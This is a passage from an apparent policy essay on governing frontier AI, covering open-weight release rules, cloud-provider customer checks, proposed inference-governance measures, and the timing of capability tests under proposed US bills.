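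Rules on open release have to apply before the weights are published. The largest open models take up only about a terabyte, so anyone can copy them, and *The Closing Window* argues that governments could never verify that every copy was gone. Scher and colleagues accept this for existing models and limit only how much further people may train them. Under the July FRONTIER text, publishing the weights of an existing frontier model counts as a substantial modification, so the developer would have to assess its risks again. A ban on release would go further, but it would take away the main source of capable models for owners of small clusters, most of whom do ordinary work. An American ban would also leave the strongest open-weight models available, because they come from China.

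Cloud providers can check their customers, much as banks do. Ansari describes proposals for providers to verify who rents a large cluster, keep records and cut off customers who break the rules. These checks suit large training runs, where a few identifiable customers rent thousands of chips for months. They are much harder to apply to inference, which involves huge numbers of small requests. Monitoring those requests would also intrude on users' privacy.

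Ansari rates 20 ways to govern inference and finds that the technology needed for 15 of them is already in commercial use. But none is adequate against a state that runs the model itself. Customer checks also miss anyone who owns the hardware, so a group might buy 1,000 H100e to avoid them. To cover that group, governments would need records of chip sales or a requirement to report clusters.

Capability tests measure what a model can do more directly than compute does, and they can catch an efficient model that falls below a compute threshold. But a government can hardly test every model, so someone has to choose which ones to test. Compute is useful for that choice, along with public benchmark scores and the number of users.

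Tests also have to come early enough. If a model is checked only before public release, as in the MONITOR Act, the developer can use it internally and a thief can steal it before it is tested. The SAFE AI Act would require tests before internal use as well, but Hashim and colleagues note that most of its measures would start only 18 months after it became law. If methods keep improving threefold a year, the compute needed for a given capability will fall to about a fifth in that time.
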